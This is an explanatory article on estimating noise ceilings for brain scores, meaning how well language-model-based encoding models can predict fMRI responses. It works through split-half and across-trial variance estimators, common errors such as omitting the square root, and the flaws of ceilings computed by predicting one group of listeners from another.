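# Noise ceilings for brain scores: how prediction between subjects bounds what a model can explain in fMRI data

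## Brain scores and the noise in fMRI recordings

A noise ceiling is the highest score that any model could reach on a given set of noisy recordings. Neuroscientists use it when they compare computational models, now often language models, with recordings of human brain activity. A brain score measures how well a model's internal activations predict the brain's responses to the same story, picture or film. Part of every recording is noise that no model can predict, so even a perfect model would score below 1, sometimes far below. Researchers therefore need to estimate the ceiling to know whether a brain score of 0.2 is poor or close to the best possible.

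### What fMRI measures

Much of this work uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygenation that follow changes in the activity of nearby neurons. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes, or voxels, and takes an image of the whole set every second or two. LeBel, Wagner and colleagues published recordings of eight people listening to podcast stories (*A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*, 2023). The voxels were 2.6 millimetres wide and the scanner took an image every two seconds, so a ten-minute story yields 300 measurements per voxel. A typical dataset has about 100,000 voxels (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, 2025), and researchers usually try to predict each one separately.

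The blood response lags neural activity by several seconds and blurs it over time. Speakers in these stories say about six words every two seconds, so a single image mixes responses to perhaps two dozen words.

Two fMRI recordings of the same person listening to the same story will differ. The scanner adds noise, and breathing, head movement and unrelated thoughts also change the measured signal. *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation* (Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who thinks about a grocery list during the experiment. Attention also drifts, and the brain adapts to what it has already heard. The amount of noise varies between brain regions, which LeBel and colleagues attribute partly to the distance from blood vessels and the folding of the cortex. A model can therefore score higher in one region than in another simply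 because the recording there is cleaner.

### Computing a brain score

*Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (Kolling and Toneva, 2026) is a typical recent study. It used LLaMA2-7B, an open language model from Meta, and recordings of seven people from the podcast dataset.

They first fed the text of a story to the model. For each word, they took the 4,096 activations at layer 15 of 32, with the preceding 256 to 512 words as context. They picked a middle layer because middle layers tend to predict the brain best. *Improve Language Model and Brain Alignment via Associative Memory* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same for LLaMA-2, whose fourteenth layer scored highest.

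Researchers next align the words with the images. Yin and colleagues assign each word to the nearest image and average the activations of words that share one. LeBel and colleagues object that this can put two words that are very close in time into different images. They, like Kolling and Toneva, instead treat each word as a spike at its midpoint, smooth the spikes with a filter and sample the result at the time of each image. To allow for the slow blood response, researchers then add delayed copies of the activations, here shifted by one to four images, or about two to eight seconds. The delays let each voxel have its own response lag.

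Now comes the fitting. For each voxel in each person, the researchers look for weights w that turn the activations x into a prediction of the measured response y. They use ridge regression, which picks the weights that minimise

Σ (y − x·w)² + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the images in the training data. The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. The penalty is there because the weights far outnumber the data. With 4,096 activations and four delays there are 16,384 weights per voxel, while nine training stories at around 370 images each supply only some 3,300 images. Without a penalty the regression could match the training stories exactly and still fail on a new one. Kolling and Toneva chose λ for each voxel by testing several values on parts of the training stories that they had set aside. The fitted map from activations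 to a voxel's response is the encoding model. The language model itself does not change at any point.

Finally, the researchers use the encoding model to predict the responses to a story that was not used to fit it. The brain score is the Pearson correlation over time between the predicted and measured responses. The details vary between studies. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), for example, the score is for a whole brain region instead of a voxel. It is the average of nine correlations, one for each scanning run, with the regression fitted each time to the other eight runs.

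The resulting scores look small. Kolling and Toneva report a squared correlation of 0.039 over the whole brain, or a correlation of about 0.2, even after dropping every voxel with an estimated noise ceiling of 0.4 or less. Yin and colleagues averaged the responses of many listeners before fitting, which removes some noise, and still got only 0.126 for GPT-2, an older language model, and 0.146 for LLaMA-2 in the left hemisphere. But a score of 1 was not attainable, so these low scores don't show that language models have almost nothing to do with the brain.

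### Signal and noise in one voxel

To see what was available, split the measured response into two parts:

response = signal + noise

The signal in an fMRI recording is the part that would recur if the same person met the same stimulus again, and the noise is the part that would not. Thoughts about groceries are real brain activity, but they count as noise because they will not come back at the same sentence next time. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that a quickened heartbeat at a tense moment in the plot is not neural but counts as signal if it happens at every hearing. A model with access to the story could in principle predict the heartbeat, but not the thoughts about groceries.

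In an invented example, eighteen people each listen to a story once, and we look at one voxel, the example voxel. In each person, its signal has a variance of 1 and its noise has a variance of 9, where variance measures how much a quantity fluctuates around its average. Signal and noise are unrelated, so the total variance is 10. All eighteen people share the same signal, but each has their own noise. Real brains are less uniform, but assuming a shared signal keeps the arithmetic simple.

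Suppose someone builds a perfect model, which predicts the signal exactly. Its correlation with one person's response is the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is 1, because the only thing that prediction and response have in common is the signal. The standard deviations are √1 and √10. The correlation is therefore

1 / (√1 × √10) = √(1/10) ≈ 0.32

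A perfect model of this voxel gets a brain score of 0.32, and more training data would not raise that score.

*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) contains a short proof that no prediction made from the stimulus alone can correlate better with a voxel's response than the signal itself does. Such a prediction has no systematic relation to the noise, so its covariance with the response equals its covariance with the signal. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that covariance cannot exceed the product of the standard deviations of the prediction and the signal, and it reaches this limit only when the prediction is a rescaled copy of the signal. The best possible correlation for any voxel is therefore the square root of the ratio of signal variance to total variance. This result describes long recordings. Over a few hundred images, chance can move a measured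 correlation somewhat up or down.

### Correlation and share of variance

There is a second way to grade the perfect model. Instead of correlating, one can ask what share of the response's variance the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (variance of the errors) / (variance of the response)

In the example voxel, the perfect model's only errors are the noise, which has a variance of 9 out of a total variance of 10, so R² is 1 − 9/10, or 10%. This agrees with the model's correlation of 0.32 on the same data, since 0.32 squared is about 0.10. The 10% is the voxel's explainable variance, the share of its total variance that is signal.

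The two measures agree in this way only when the predictions have the right size. Double every prediction of the perfect model and the correlation stays at 0.32, because correlation depends on the ups and downs and not on their scale. The errors, however, now have a variance of 10, and R² falls to zero. Triple the predictions and R² is −30%. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, give the general relation. If r is the correlation and γ is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the responses, then, provided both have the same mean,

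R² = 2rγ − γ²

This is largest when γ equals r, where it equals r². A squared correlation is therefore the share of variance a model would explain after the best rescaling of its predictions.

The difference matters in practice because the ridge penalty shrinks predictions. LeBel and colleagues warn that a heavily penalised model can explain very little variance and still correlate well with the data, so the λ a researcher selects can depend on which measure they use.

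A more common mistake is to compare a correlation with a ceiling that measures a share of variance. If a model's predictions correlate at 0.2 with the example voxel, it reaches 63% of the maximum correlation of 0.32. It also explains 4% of the variance out of a possible 10%, or 40%. Both percentages are correct, but a reader needs to know which one a paper reports. Dividing the correlation of 0.2 by the 0.10 of explainable variance would make this mediocre model look twice as good as a perfect one. Researchers often estimate the ceiling by correlating two halves of their data, which gives a number that looks like a maximum correlation but measures a share of variance. The literature review in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* suggests that most users of this method misread it as a maximum correlation, so their ceilings are too low and their models seem closer to the ceiling than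 they are.

### Why other people stand in for repetitions

The signal is whatever recurs, so finding it requires some form of repetition. The direct way is to play the stimulus to the same person again. *The human language processing system straightens natural speech* uses recordings of nine people who heard the same podcast stories between four and ten times, and averages the responses over hearings.

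Few experiments with stories or films can repeat much of their material, because scanner time is limited and an hour spent on repeats is an hour without new material for fitting the encoding model. LeBel and colleagues found that their predictions improved as they added training stories, up to a plateau, and they repeated only one of their 27 stories, which they kept for testing. Repetition can also change the response. Nastase and colleagues, in their 2019 tutorial, caution that repeated exposure leads to habituation and that experience changes how people process a stimulus. In *Memorable Audiovisual Narratives Synchronize Sensory and Supramodal Neural Responses*, a study of memory that recorded electrical activity at the scalp, a second showing would have strengthened the memories being studied. *The Variability of Neural Responses to Naturalistic Videos* describes a single showing as closer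 to ordinary life, where people mostly meet things for the first time. Because people respond somewhat differently to a story the second time they hear it, even a design with repeats does not measure exactly the same response twice.

For these reasons, many studies play the stimulus once to each person. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), no participant saw any stimulus twice, so a ceiling could be estimated only by comparing participants. Large public collections also suit this approach. *The "Narratives" fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension* (Nastase, Liu and colleagues, 2021) pooled scans of 345 people across 27 stories, with 16 to 82 listeners per story.

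Recordings from other people can replace repeated recordings from one person because everyone hears the same words at the same moments. The 2019 tutorial divides a voxel's response into a part that all listeners share, a part that the story triggers in only one listener, and everything unrelated to the story. Listeners' movements and unrelated thoughts are not synchronized, so if their responses rise and fall together over a whole story, the shared part must be the cause. Averaging across listeners keeps this part and reduces the rest. In the example voxel, averaging all eighteen people leaves the signal variance at 1 but lowers the noise variance from 9 to 9/18, or 0.5. The average of the other listeners can therefore substitute for the unavailable perfect model.

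In the Narratives collection, one listener's response in early auditory cortex, which closely follows the sound of speech, correlated with the average response of the other listeners at 0.55 in the left hemisphere and 0.49 in the right. These correlations are high for fMRI, and they come from a region where one would expect people to respond most alike.

The substitution can count one person's signal as noise. If a story reminds one listener of a childhood friend, the memory may return at every hearing, so the response to it is signal for that listener. Other listeners don't have that memory, so a comparison between people treats the response as noise. The example voxel has no such personal signal, but in real recordings the size of this signal is hard to know.

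Still, with repetitions of either kind, researchers can ask how much of the explainable variance a model explains, where explainable variance is the variance that any model could explain. Maier and colleagues frame the question this way, which is more useful than asking only how high a brain score is.

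## From reliability to a noise ceiling

The perfect model of the example voxel scored only 0.32 because it had to predict one person's response, noise included. Researchers with several recordings of the response to the same stimulus often average them before testing a model. Averaging removes some of the noise, which raises the ceiling by an amount we can calculate.

### What averaging does to the ceiling

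Suppose that n people each hear a story once, or that one person hears it n times. Let S be the variance of the signal and N the variance of the noise in a single recording. If the signal is the same in all n recordings, averaging doesn't change it. If the noise is independent across recordings, its variances add, so the summed noise has a variance of nN. Dividing that sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n², which leaves N/n. The averaged response therefore has a total variance of S + N/n.

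As with a single recording, a perfect model's covariance with the response is S, so its correlation with the average is

S / (√S × √(S + N/n)) = √(S / (S + N/n))

This is the group-average ceiling, the highest brain score any model can reach when it predicts an average of n recordings. For the example voxel, with S = 1 and N = 9, the ceiling is as follows.

| Recordings averaged | Noise variance left | Explainable variance | Ceiling on the correlation |
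|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 18% | 0.43 |
| 9 | 1 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 18 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 92% | 0.96 |

The ceiling for the average approaches 1 as recordings are added. The single-subject ceiling, √(S / (S + N)), stays at 0.32 for this voxel however many listeners the study has, because adding people doesn't reduce the noise in any one person's recording.

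A brain score of 0.6 would thus be respectable for the average response of eighteen people but impossible for the response of one of them. Maier and colleagues write that researchers usually average repeated recordings of the same person but tend to keep different people's recordings separate, because averaging across people would remove what is individual in each response and because voxels are hard to match between brains.

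The ceiling also depends on the stimuli, since S measures how much the signal varies across the test stimuli. *AVID* (2026) presents a dataset on the mental images that sounds evoke, and reports separate ceilings for the 100 stimuli that each participant imagined most vividly and the 100 imagined least vividly. In some regions the ceiling was higher for the vivid stimuli, although the participants and scanner were the same.

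Nobody knows S and N for a real voxel, so researchers estimate the ceiling from the recordings, mostly in one of two ways.

### Correlating two halves of the data

The older method comes from mental testing. In 1910 the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published on noise in test scores. A test score is an average over many questions, and the test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. For a voxel, moments in the story take the place of people, and recordings take the place of questions. The reliability of the averaged response is then S / (S + N/n), which is its explainable variance. The ceiling on the correlation is the square root of the reliability.

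To estimate it for the example voxel, we split the eighteen listeners at random into two groups of nine, average the responses within each group, and correlate the two averages over time. Each average has a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 9/9 = 1, so its standard deviation is √2. The two averages share only the signal, so their covariance is 1. The split-half correlation is therefore 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5.

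This is the reliability of an average of nine people, and the study has eighteen. The Spearman-Brown correction makes up the difference. Write r for the split-half correlation and h for the noise variance in each half-average, so that r = S / (S + h). Rearranging gives h = S(1 − r)/r. The full average contains twice as many recordings and so half as much noise, h/2. Its reliability is

S / (S + h/2) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)/(2r)) = 2r / (1 + r)

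For the example voxel this is 2 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. Taking the square root gives 0.82, the ceiling in the table.

The result of a single split depends on which subjects fall in each half, since one group of nine may happen to contain the restless listeners. There are 24,310 ways to divide eighteen people into two groups of nine, so researchers repeat the calculation over many of them and average. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* takes the square root for each split and averages the roots, while Maier and colleagues advise averaging the corrected values before taking the square root, to avoid adding a further bias. They also advise against the method when the number of recordings is odd, because the halves are then unequal.

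Spearman and Brown's formula has a more general form. If one average has reliability ρ, an average with k times as many recordings has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Setting k to 2 gives the correction above. Setting it to 1/18 converts the reliability of the eighteen-person average, 0.67, to that of a single recording, 0.10. The square root of 0.10 is the single-subject ceiling, 0.32. One reliability estimate therefore gives both the single-subject and group-average ceilings, as long as everyone has the same signal. With 36 listeners, the same formula gives a reliability of 0.8 and a group-average ceiling of 0.89.

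### Measuring the noise directly

The across-trial variance method estimates noise without splitting the data into halves. All eighteen people have the same signal at any one moment in the story, so any disagreement among them at that moment must be noise.

One first subtracts each recording's average over time, because a constant difference between recordings would otherwise count as noise. One then computes the variance across people at each image and averages it over images, which gives 9 in the example voxel. Dividing by 18 gives 0.5, the noise variance that remains in the group average. The variance of the group average over time is 1.5, so the signal variance is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The signal variance is 1/1.5 = 0.67 of the group average's variance, and the square root of 0.67 is again 0.82.

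The variance across people has to be calculated with n − 1 in the denominator, and Maier and colleagues list dividing by n as a common error. The error hardly matters with eighteen people, where it gives a ceiling of 0.83. With only two recordings, it halves the noise estimate and raises the example voxel's ceiling from 0.43 to 0.77.

This approach grew out of work on single neurons. Sahani and Linden (2002) tested how well a model linear in the sound's spectrogram could account for responses in the primary auditory cortex. They first estimated how much of the response the stimulus drove, because a neuron's response varies even when the same sound is repeated. On average, the linear models captured less than half of the stimulus-driven part.

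The quantity they estimated goes by the name of signal power, and it is the signal variance S. *Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses*, a later study of the auditory system, writes it as

S = (variance of the sum of the recordings − sum of their variances) / (n(n − 1))

The formula works because the signal is the same in every recording, while the noise is independent. In the example voxel, the sum of eighteen recordings has a signal variance of 18² × 1, or 324, and a noise variance of 18 × 9, or 162, for a total of 486. The eighteen separate variances add up to 180. The difference is 306, and dividing it by 18 × 17 gives 1, the signal variance. Once each recording has a mean of zero, this is a rearrangement of the across-trial variance calculation.

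Hsu, Borst and Theunissen (2004) combined the two lines of work in *Quantifying variability in neural responses and its application for the validation of model predictions*. They expressed a model's correlation as a fraction of the highest attainable correlation, which they estimated from split halves with the Spearman-Brown correction. In *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016) derived the same upper limit from signal power, without splitting the data.

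Both methods are now common in fMRI. Maier and colleagues list LeBel and colleagues as using split halves for the podcast recordings, and *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) as using across-trial variance. Both methods need at least two recordings. When neurons were recorded only once, *Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses* does not divide their scores by a noise ceiling, which amounts to assuming that the recording has no noise.

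### How the estimators compare on fMRI data

Lage-Castellanos and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated voxels, where they knew the true signal and therefore the true ceiling. They simulated responses to 168 stimuli, added several kinds of noise and ran each simulation 100 times.

At that time some researchers computed ceilings by simulation. They estimated the signal and noise variances, generated artificial signals, added artificial noise and took the median correlation between the clean and noisy versions. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues showed that the square-root formula gives the same answer faster. The formula took 0.00007 seconds per voxel and the simulation took 0.06, so for a brain of 100,000 voxels the formula would take seven seconds instead of an hour and forty minutes.

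The source of the noise estimate did matter. Some methods estimate the noise from scatter within a single scanning run, using a statistical model of the noise. The simplest such model assumes that the noise in one image is unrelated to the noise in the next. Real fMRI noise is correlated from image to image, and when the simulated noise was too, this model underestimated its effect and put the ceiling too high. Accounting for the correlation solved that problem. But when the simulated response itself varied from run to run, as it might when a participant tires, every method based on noise within runs failed. The split-half method and the method based on variance across runs still gave the right ceiling on average, though the split-half estimates varied more.

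Lage-Castellanos and colleagues then compared the two remaining methods on real fMRI data from ten people, who each heard 168 sounds six times in a 7-tesla scanner. The methods agreed well in voxels with a strong signal and poorly in those with a weak one, and the split-half ceilings were slightly higher in all ten people. They suspected that either the small number of runs or some dependence between the repetitions caused the difference, and suggested using the lower estimate.

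Another possible contributor follows from the algebra in Maier and colleagues' paper. In long recordings, the split-half method never gives a lower ceiling than across-trial variance, and it gives a higher one whenever the two halves differ in how much they fluctuate. Suppose one half-average of the example voxel has a noise variance of 0.5 and the other 1.5. The full average is as noisy as before, but the halves now correlate at 0.52 and the estimated ceiling is 0.825, slightly above the true value of 0.816. Maier and colleagues also found the two methods nearly identical on the real recordings they examined. Since across-trial variance uses all the recordings at once and works with an odd number of them, it seems the better default.

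Simulations by Lage-Castellanos and colleagues also showed a limit of the noise ceiling. It accounts only for noise in the test data, as if there were unlimited data for fitting the encoding model. They used ridge regression to fit a model with the same features that had generated the simulated responses, and its score stayed below the ceiling even at the best value of λ. Part of the gap between a real model's score and the ceiling can therefore come from the fitting rather than from the model's features.

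### The missing square root

The last step of both methods is easy to leave out, a mistake that *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* describes. The corrected split-half value is the ceiling on the share of variance explained, and its square root is the ceiling on the correlation.

The split-half value is the correlation between two halves of the data, and noise in each half lowers it. The brain score is the correlation between a model's predictions and the measured response. A perfect model's predictions contain no noise, so only the noise in the response lowers its score.

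In classical test theory, the correlation between two noisy measurements of the same thing is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The two halves of the example voxel each have a reliability of 0.5, so their correlation is √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.5. A perfect model has a reliability of 1 and the average of all eighteen people has a reliability of 0.67, so their correlation is √(1 × 0.67), or 0.82. The same rule covers noisy models. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which compares neural networks with people's ratings of how authentic an image looks, uses it to adjust the ceiling because ten variants of a model gave somewhat different predictions.

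If a language model's predictions correlate at 0.6 with the eighteen-person average of the example voxel, the model reaches 73% of the 0.82 ceiling. A researcher who forgets the square root compares 0.6 with the reliability of 0.67 and reports 90%, which suggests that almost nothing is left to explain. In terms of variance, the model explains 0.36 of a possible 0.67, or 54%, so 90% is wrong on either scale. The same mistake would put a model that scores 0.7 at 105% of the ceiling and a perfect model at 122%.

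Leaving out the square root multiplies the true percentage by one over the ceiling, so the size of the error depends on the voxel. Where the ceiling is 0.95, a model's score is about 5% above its true value. Where the ceiling is 0.32, as for one person's response in the example voxel, the score is more than three times its true value. The error is therefore largest in noisy regions and in studies that predict individual people, and it can change the ranking of brain regions because it inflates some regions' scores more than others.

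Dividing R² by the rooted ceiling is the opposite error. It gives 0.36/0.82, or 44%, which understates the model's performance because the root applies only to correlations. *AVID* correctly omits the root because it reports its ceilings as a percentage of variance. Its formula for the average of two presentations, 100 × S / (S + N/2), would give 18% for the example voxel. Comparing that figure with a correlation requires taking the root first, which turns 18% into 0.43.

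### When the assumptions fail

The calculations so far assume that the noise in different recordings is independent, that the signal is identical in all of them, and that the recordings are long enough for chance fluctuations to average out. Real data meet these conditions only approximately, and some of the resulting errors make the estimated ceiling too high while others make it too low.

Noise that is common to several recordings makes the ceiling too high, because both methods count anything the recordings share as signal. Suppose that one of the nine units of noise variance in the example voxel were a slow drift that was the same in all eighteen recordings. The variance of the group average would then be 1 for the signal, 1 for the drift and 8/18 for the remaining noise, or 2.44 in total. Both methods would give a ceiling of √(2/2.44), or 0.90. But no model of the story can predict the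 drift, so the true ceiling is √(1/2.44), or 0.64. Maier and colleagues see this risk mainly when repetitions fall within the same scanning run, and recommend filtering out slow drifts beforehand. It should matter less for different people scanned on different days, because their recordings are unlikely to share much noise.

A signal that changes between recordings has the opposite effect and makes the ceiling too low. Apart from familiarity effects, a listener may be in a different state of mind a week later. Both methods treat the resulting disagreement as noise, although part of it is a systematic response to the stimulus under those circumstances. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of recordings. Maier and colleagues say it is an open question how large the error is when all the recordings come from one person. It is certainly larger when they come from different people,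 whose brains may respond differently.

When a recording covers only a few hundred images, two half-averages with no shared signal will still correlate slightly by chance, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively. A negative correlation has no real square root, so researchers set the ceiling to zero in those cases. This removes the errors that are too low but keeps those that are too high, so the average estimate for a weak voxel is biased upward.

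The effect is large because the correction and the square root both magnify small numbers. Take a voxel with no signal and a test of 100 independent images. The correlation between the halves will typically be around 0.07 by chance, either positive or negative. A correlation of −0.07 gives a ceiling of 0, but +0.07 becomes 0.13 after the Spearman-Brown correction and 0.36 after the square root. Across many such voxels, the estimated ceiling averages about 0.17, although the true ceiling is 0. Maier and colleagues show that for weak voxels this error can shrink with just the fourth root of the recording's length, so a test a hundred times longer would still leave about a third of it. The error is larger in fMRI because neighbouring images resemble each other, so 100 images hold less information than 100 independent measurements.

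Adding recordings is a better remedy because it raises the voxel's true ceiling out of the range where chance dominates. In simulations that Maier and colleagues built to resemble real datasets, estimates were biased upward when there were few recordings and the ceiling was low, and the bias vanished as recordings were added. They also divided recordings of sixteen people watching a 48-minute television episode into windows of different lengths. As the windows grew, the estimates settled quickly in the primary visual cortex, where the signal is strong, and more slowly in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. There, some weak voxels had estimates that were too high, while some stronger ones had estimates that were slightly too low.

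The bias matters especially when researchers use the ceiling to decide which voxels to keep. Suppose they compute a split-half ceiling from 300 images recorded during a ten-minute story, and keep voxels above 0.4, the cut-off that Kolling and Toneva used. Even if all 300 images were independent, about one in fifteen voxels with no signal would pass. In a brain of 100,000 voxels, many of which don't respond to the story, that could be several thousand. No model can predict these voxels, so including them would lower the average score.

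## Predicting one group of subjects from another

A brain score depends on the regression as well as the model, so even a model with the right features can fall short of its ceiling. One response is to estimate the ceiling with the same kind of regression. Researchers replace the language model with one group of listeners and test how well that group's brain responses predict another group's. This two-group ceiling is usually lower than the score a perfect model would get, even though the comparison looks fair.

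### The procedure

Yin and colleagues used this method alongside their scores for GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. They used 15 of the 27 stories in the Narratives collection, leaving out the short ones. Their data were on a standard template of the cortical surface with about 41,000 points per hemisphere, so a given point marks roughly the same place in every brain. These points serve as voxels, and I will call them that here.

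To score a language model, they fitted the encoding model to the average response of everyone who heard a story. They divided the data into twenty parts and tested a regression on each part after fitting it to the other nineteen. This procedure gave left-hemisphere scores of 0.126 for GPT-2 and 0.146 for LLaMA-2, and a right-hemisphere score of 0.135 for LLaMA-2. These scores are averages over all voxels, including many that hardly respond to a story.

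The ceiling takes five steps:

1. Split everyone who heard the same story at random into two groups, A and B.
2. Average the responses within each group.
3. Fit a linear map g that predicts group B's average from group A's, in place of the map from the language model's activations.
4. On data held out from the fit, correlate the predictions with group B's measured average.
5. Repeat with new random splits.

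If A and B stand for the two groups' average responses in voxel i, the ceiling for that voxel is

ceiling = corr(g(A), B)

Yin and colleagues show the ceiling as a map of the cortex, beside the maps of the two models' scores. They describe it as the highest possible brain score for this dataset with a linear regression, but they give no number for it and don't divide any score by it. Their main results don't need a ceiling. For instance, they found that training LLaMA-2 on examples of what a listener might associate with a story improved its brain predictions by 2% to 7% in regions linked to associative memory. Dividing by a ceiling wouldn't change the percentage gain in any one voxel, because both scores would be divided by the same number. But a reader who wants to know whether 0.146 is a good score can only compare it with the map.

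### One voxel as predictor

The formula pairs a voxel in group A with the same voxel in group B. On that reading, the linear map has a single predictor and amounts to a straight line:

prediction = a + b × (group A's average)

In the example voxel, the averages of two groups of nine subjects each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. The best-fitting slope b is the covariance divided by the variance of group A's average, or 1/2. The regression halves the predictions because half the variance of group A's average is noise. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so it is 0.5 with or without the regression.

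The ridge penalty only shrinks the slope, which doesn't change the correlation. A fitted line can change a correlation only by flipping its sign, if the slope is negative. That should happen only in voxels with almost no signal, where the slope is a matter of chance. The map also doesn't need the delayed copies of features that an encoding model uses to account for the slow blood response, because both groups' responses lag the story by about the same time. With one voxel as the predictor, the two-group ceiling is therefore a plain split-half correlation.

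### Many voxels as predictors

The regression makes a real difference when it can draw on other voxels. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2024) used this version in *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*, before Yin and colleagues presented their test as new. They used recordings of 49 English speakers listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in nine runs of about ten minutes. They split the listeners into groups of 24 and 25, averaged the recordings within each group, and predicted every voxel in one group from all 25,870 voxels in the other. They fitted the map on eight runs, tested it on the ninth, and averaged the results over the runs and over ten random splits.

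Extra voxels help because neighbouring voxels often carry similar signals. Suppose that ten voxels in group A all carry the example voxel's signal, each with its own independent noise. The regression can average them, which lowers the noise variance in the predictor from 1 to 0.1. The correlation with group B is then

1 / (√1.1 × √2) ≈ 0.67

instead of 0.5. With four such voxels it would be 0.63. With an unlimited number it would approach 1/√2, or 0.71, and no map could do better than that on long recordings, because group B's average is still half noise. In practice the gain will be smaller, since neighbouring voxels in the same heads share some of their noise. A many-voxel map can also make up for some of the differences in where people's brains carry a signal, which a comparison of single voxels cannot.

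Extra voxels can also make the prediction worse. Eight runs of *The Little Prince* supply roughly 2,200 training images, so the regression has more than ten predictors for each image. With so many weights, it will fit some of the noise in the training runs. Maier and colleagues show, for the related case of predicting one person from many others, that this error grows with the number of predictors and can push the result below the plain correlation. Using every voxel as a predictor would cause the same problem in the Narratives data, because the template has more than 80,000 points and the whole collection, as Nastase and colleagues tabulate it, contains only 11,149 images of distinct story material.

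The choice of test data matters more here than with one voxel. Neighbouring images resemble each other, so if the test images were scattered among the training images, a flexible map could score better by reproducing noise it had already fitted, and the ceiling would be too high. Maier and colleagues recommend testing on blocks of consecutive images, with gaps between them and the training data. Holding out an entire run, as Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier do, has much the same effect.

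A many-voxel ceiling can therefore lie above or below the split-half correlation, depending on how much the extra voxels improve prediction and how much they add to overfitting. Two studies that both predict one group of subjects from another may have measured different quantities.

### The half-sample mismatch

Yin and colleagues score the language model on the average of all the listeners, but they compute the ceiling on averages of half the listeners. Their formula omits both the Spearman-Brown correction for the halved sample and the square root that accounts for the noise in group A's average.

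The example voxel shows how much each omission affects the result. The table includes a perfect model and a language model that scores 0.6 on the average of all eighteen listeners.

| Predictor | Response to predict | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | Average of 18 people | 0.82 |
| Perfect model | Average of 9 people | 0.71 |
| Average of 9 other people | Average of 9 people | 0.50 |
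| Language model | Average of 18 people | 0.60 |
| Same language model | Average of 9 people | 0.52 |

Halving the number of people in the target lowers a perfect model's score from 0.82 to 0.71. Predicting from nine noisy people instead of a perfect model lowers it further, to 0.50, which is the larger loss. The language model's 0.6 would be 120% of this two-group ceiling but only 73% of the true one, and a perfect model would reach 163% of the two-group ceiling. With ten helpful neighbours, the two-group ceiling rises to 0.67 and the language model seems to reach 89% of it, which is more believable but still higher than the true 73%.

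More random splits do not help. They only make the estimate of 0.50 more exact.

The table also shows that scoring the language model on nine people's average, to match the ceiling's sample size, would lower its score to 0.52. This is still above the ceiling of 0.50 because the ceiling still comes from a noisy predictor.

*The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain* (2025) matches the samples in this way and gives both a lower and an upper bound on the ceiling. The study recorded electrical activity at the scalp while people saw each of 200 test images 80 times. The model's score is its correlation with the average of 40 randomly chosen repetitions. The lower bound is the correlation between the averages of the two halves of 40. The upper bound is the correlation between the average of one half and the average of all 80 repetitions, which share some noise because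 the 80 include that half. Applied to two groups of nine listeners in the example voxel, this method would give a lower bound of 0.50 and an upper bound of 0.87. The true ceiling for a nine-person average, 0.71, lies between them. A good model can score above the lower bound, but with both bounds reported, readers would not mistake a score of 0.52 for a perfect one.

The mismatch is worse for studies that measure the share of variance explained. The one-voxel map, with its slope of 1/2, explains 25% of the variance in group B's average. The true limit for the average of all eighteen people is 67%. A language model that correlates at 0.6 explains up to 36%, which would be 144% of the supposed ceiling of 25%.

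### Correcting the ceiling

For the one-voxel version, researchers can correlate the two groups' averages without a regression, then apply the Spearman-Brown correction and take the square root. These steps raise the example voxel's value from 0.5 to 0.82. This needs no new data, so anyone who has published a map of one-voxel two-group values could convert it in a line of code.

An odd number of listeners makes little difference with groups this large. Splitting 49 people into 24 and 25 changes the example voxel's corrected ceiling by less than 0.0001.

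The many-voxel version is harder to correct. Applying the same two steps to the 0.67 from the ten-neighbour example gives 0.90, which is above the true ceiling of 0.82. The result is too high because the Spearman-Brown correction assumes that the predictor is as noisy as the target, but the regression has already removed most of the predictor's noise.

One can still estimate a range for the ceiling. If the predictor had no noise left, the squared correlation, 0.67² or 0.45, would be the reliability of group B's average. Applying the correction and taking the square root would then give a ceiling of 0.79. The predictor's actual noise lies between the two extremes, so the true ceiling lies between 0.79 and 0.90. This range assumes that the map predicts at least as well as the same voxel would alone. If overfitting has made it worse, the true ceiling may be above 0.90. For group averages, it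 is simpler to correlate each voxel with its counterpart and correct the result.

### How the gap shrinks with more subjects

With n listeners who all share the same signal, the one-voxel version gives

two-group value = S / (S + 2N/n)

Like the group-average ceiling, this approaches 1 as n grows, so the gap between them approaches zero. The table compares the two for the example voxel, using the numbers of listeners that Nastase and colleagues list for four of the stories.

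| Story | Listeners | Two-group value | True ceiling | Perfect model as share of two-group value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lucy" | 16 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 170% |
| "Slumlord" | 18 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 163% |
| "Sherlock" | 36 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 134% |
| "Pie Man" | 82 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 116% |

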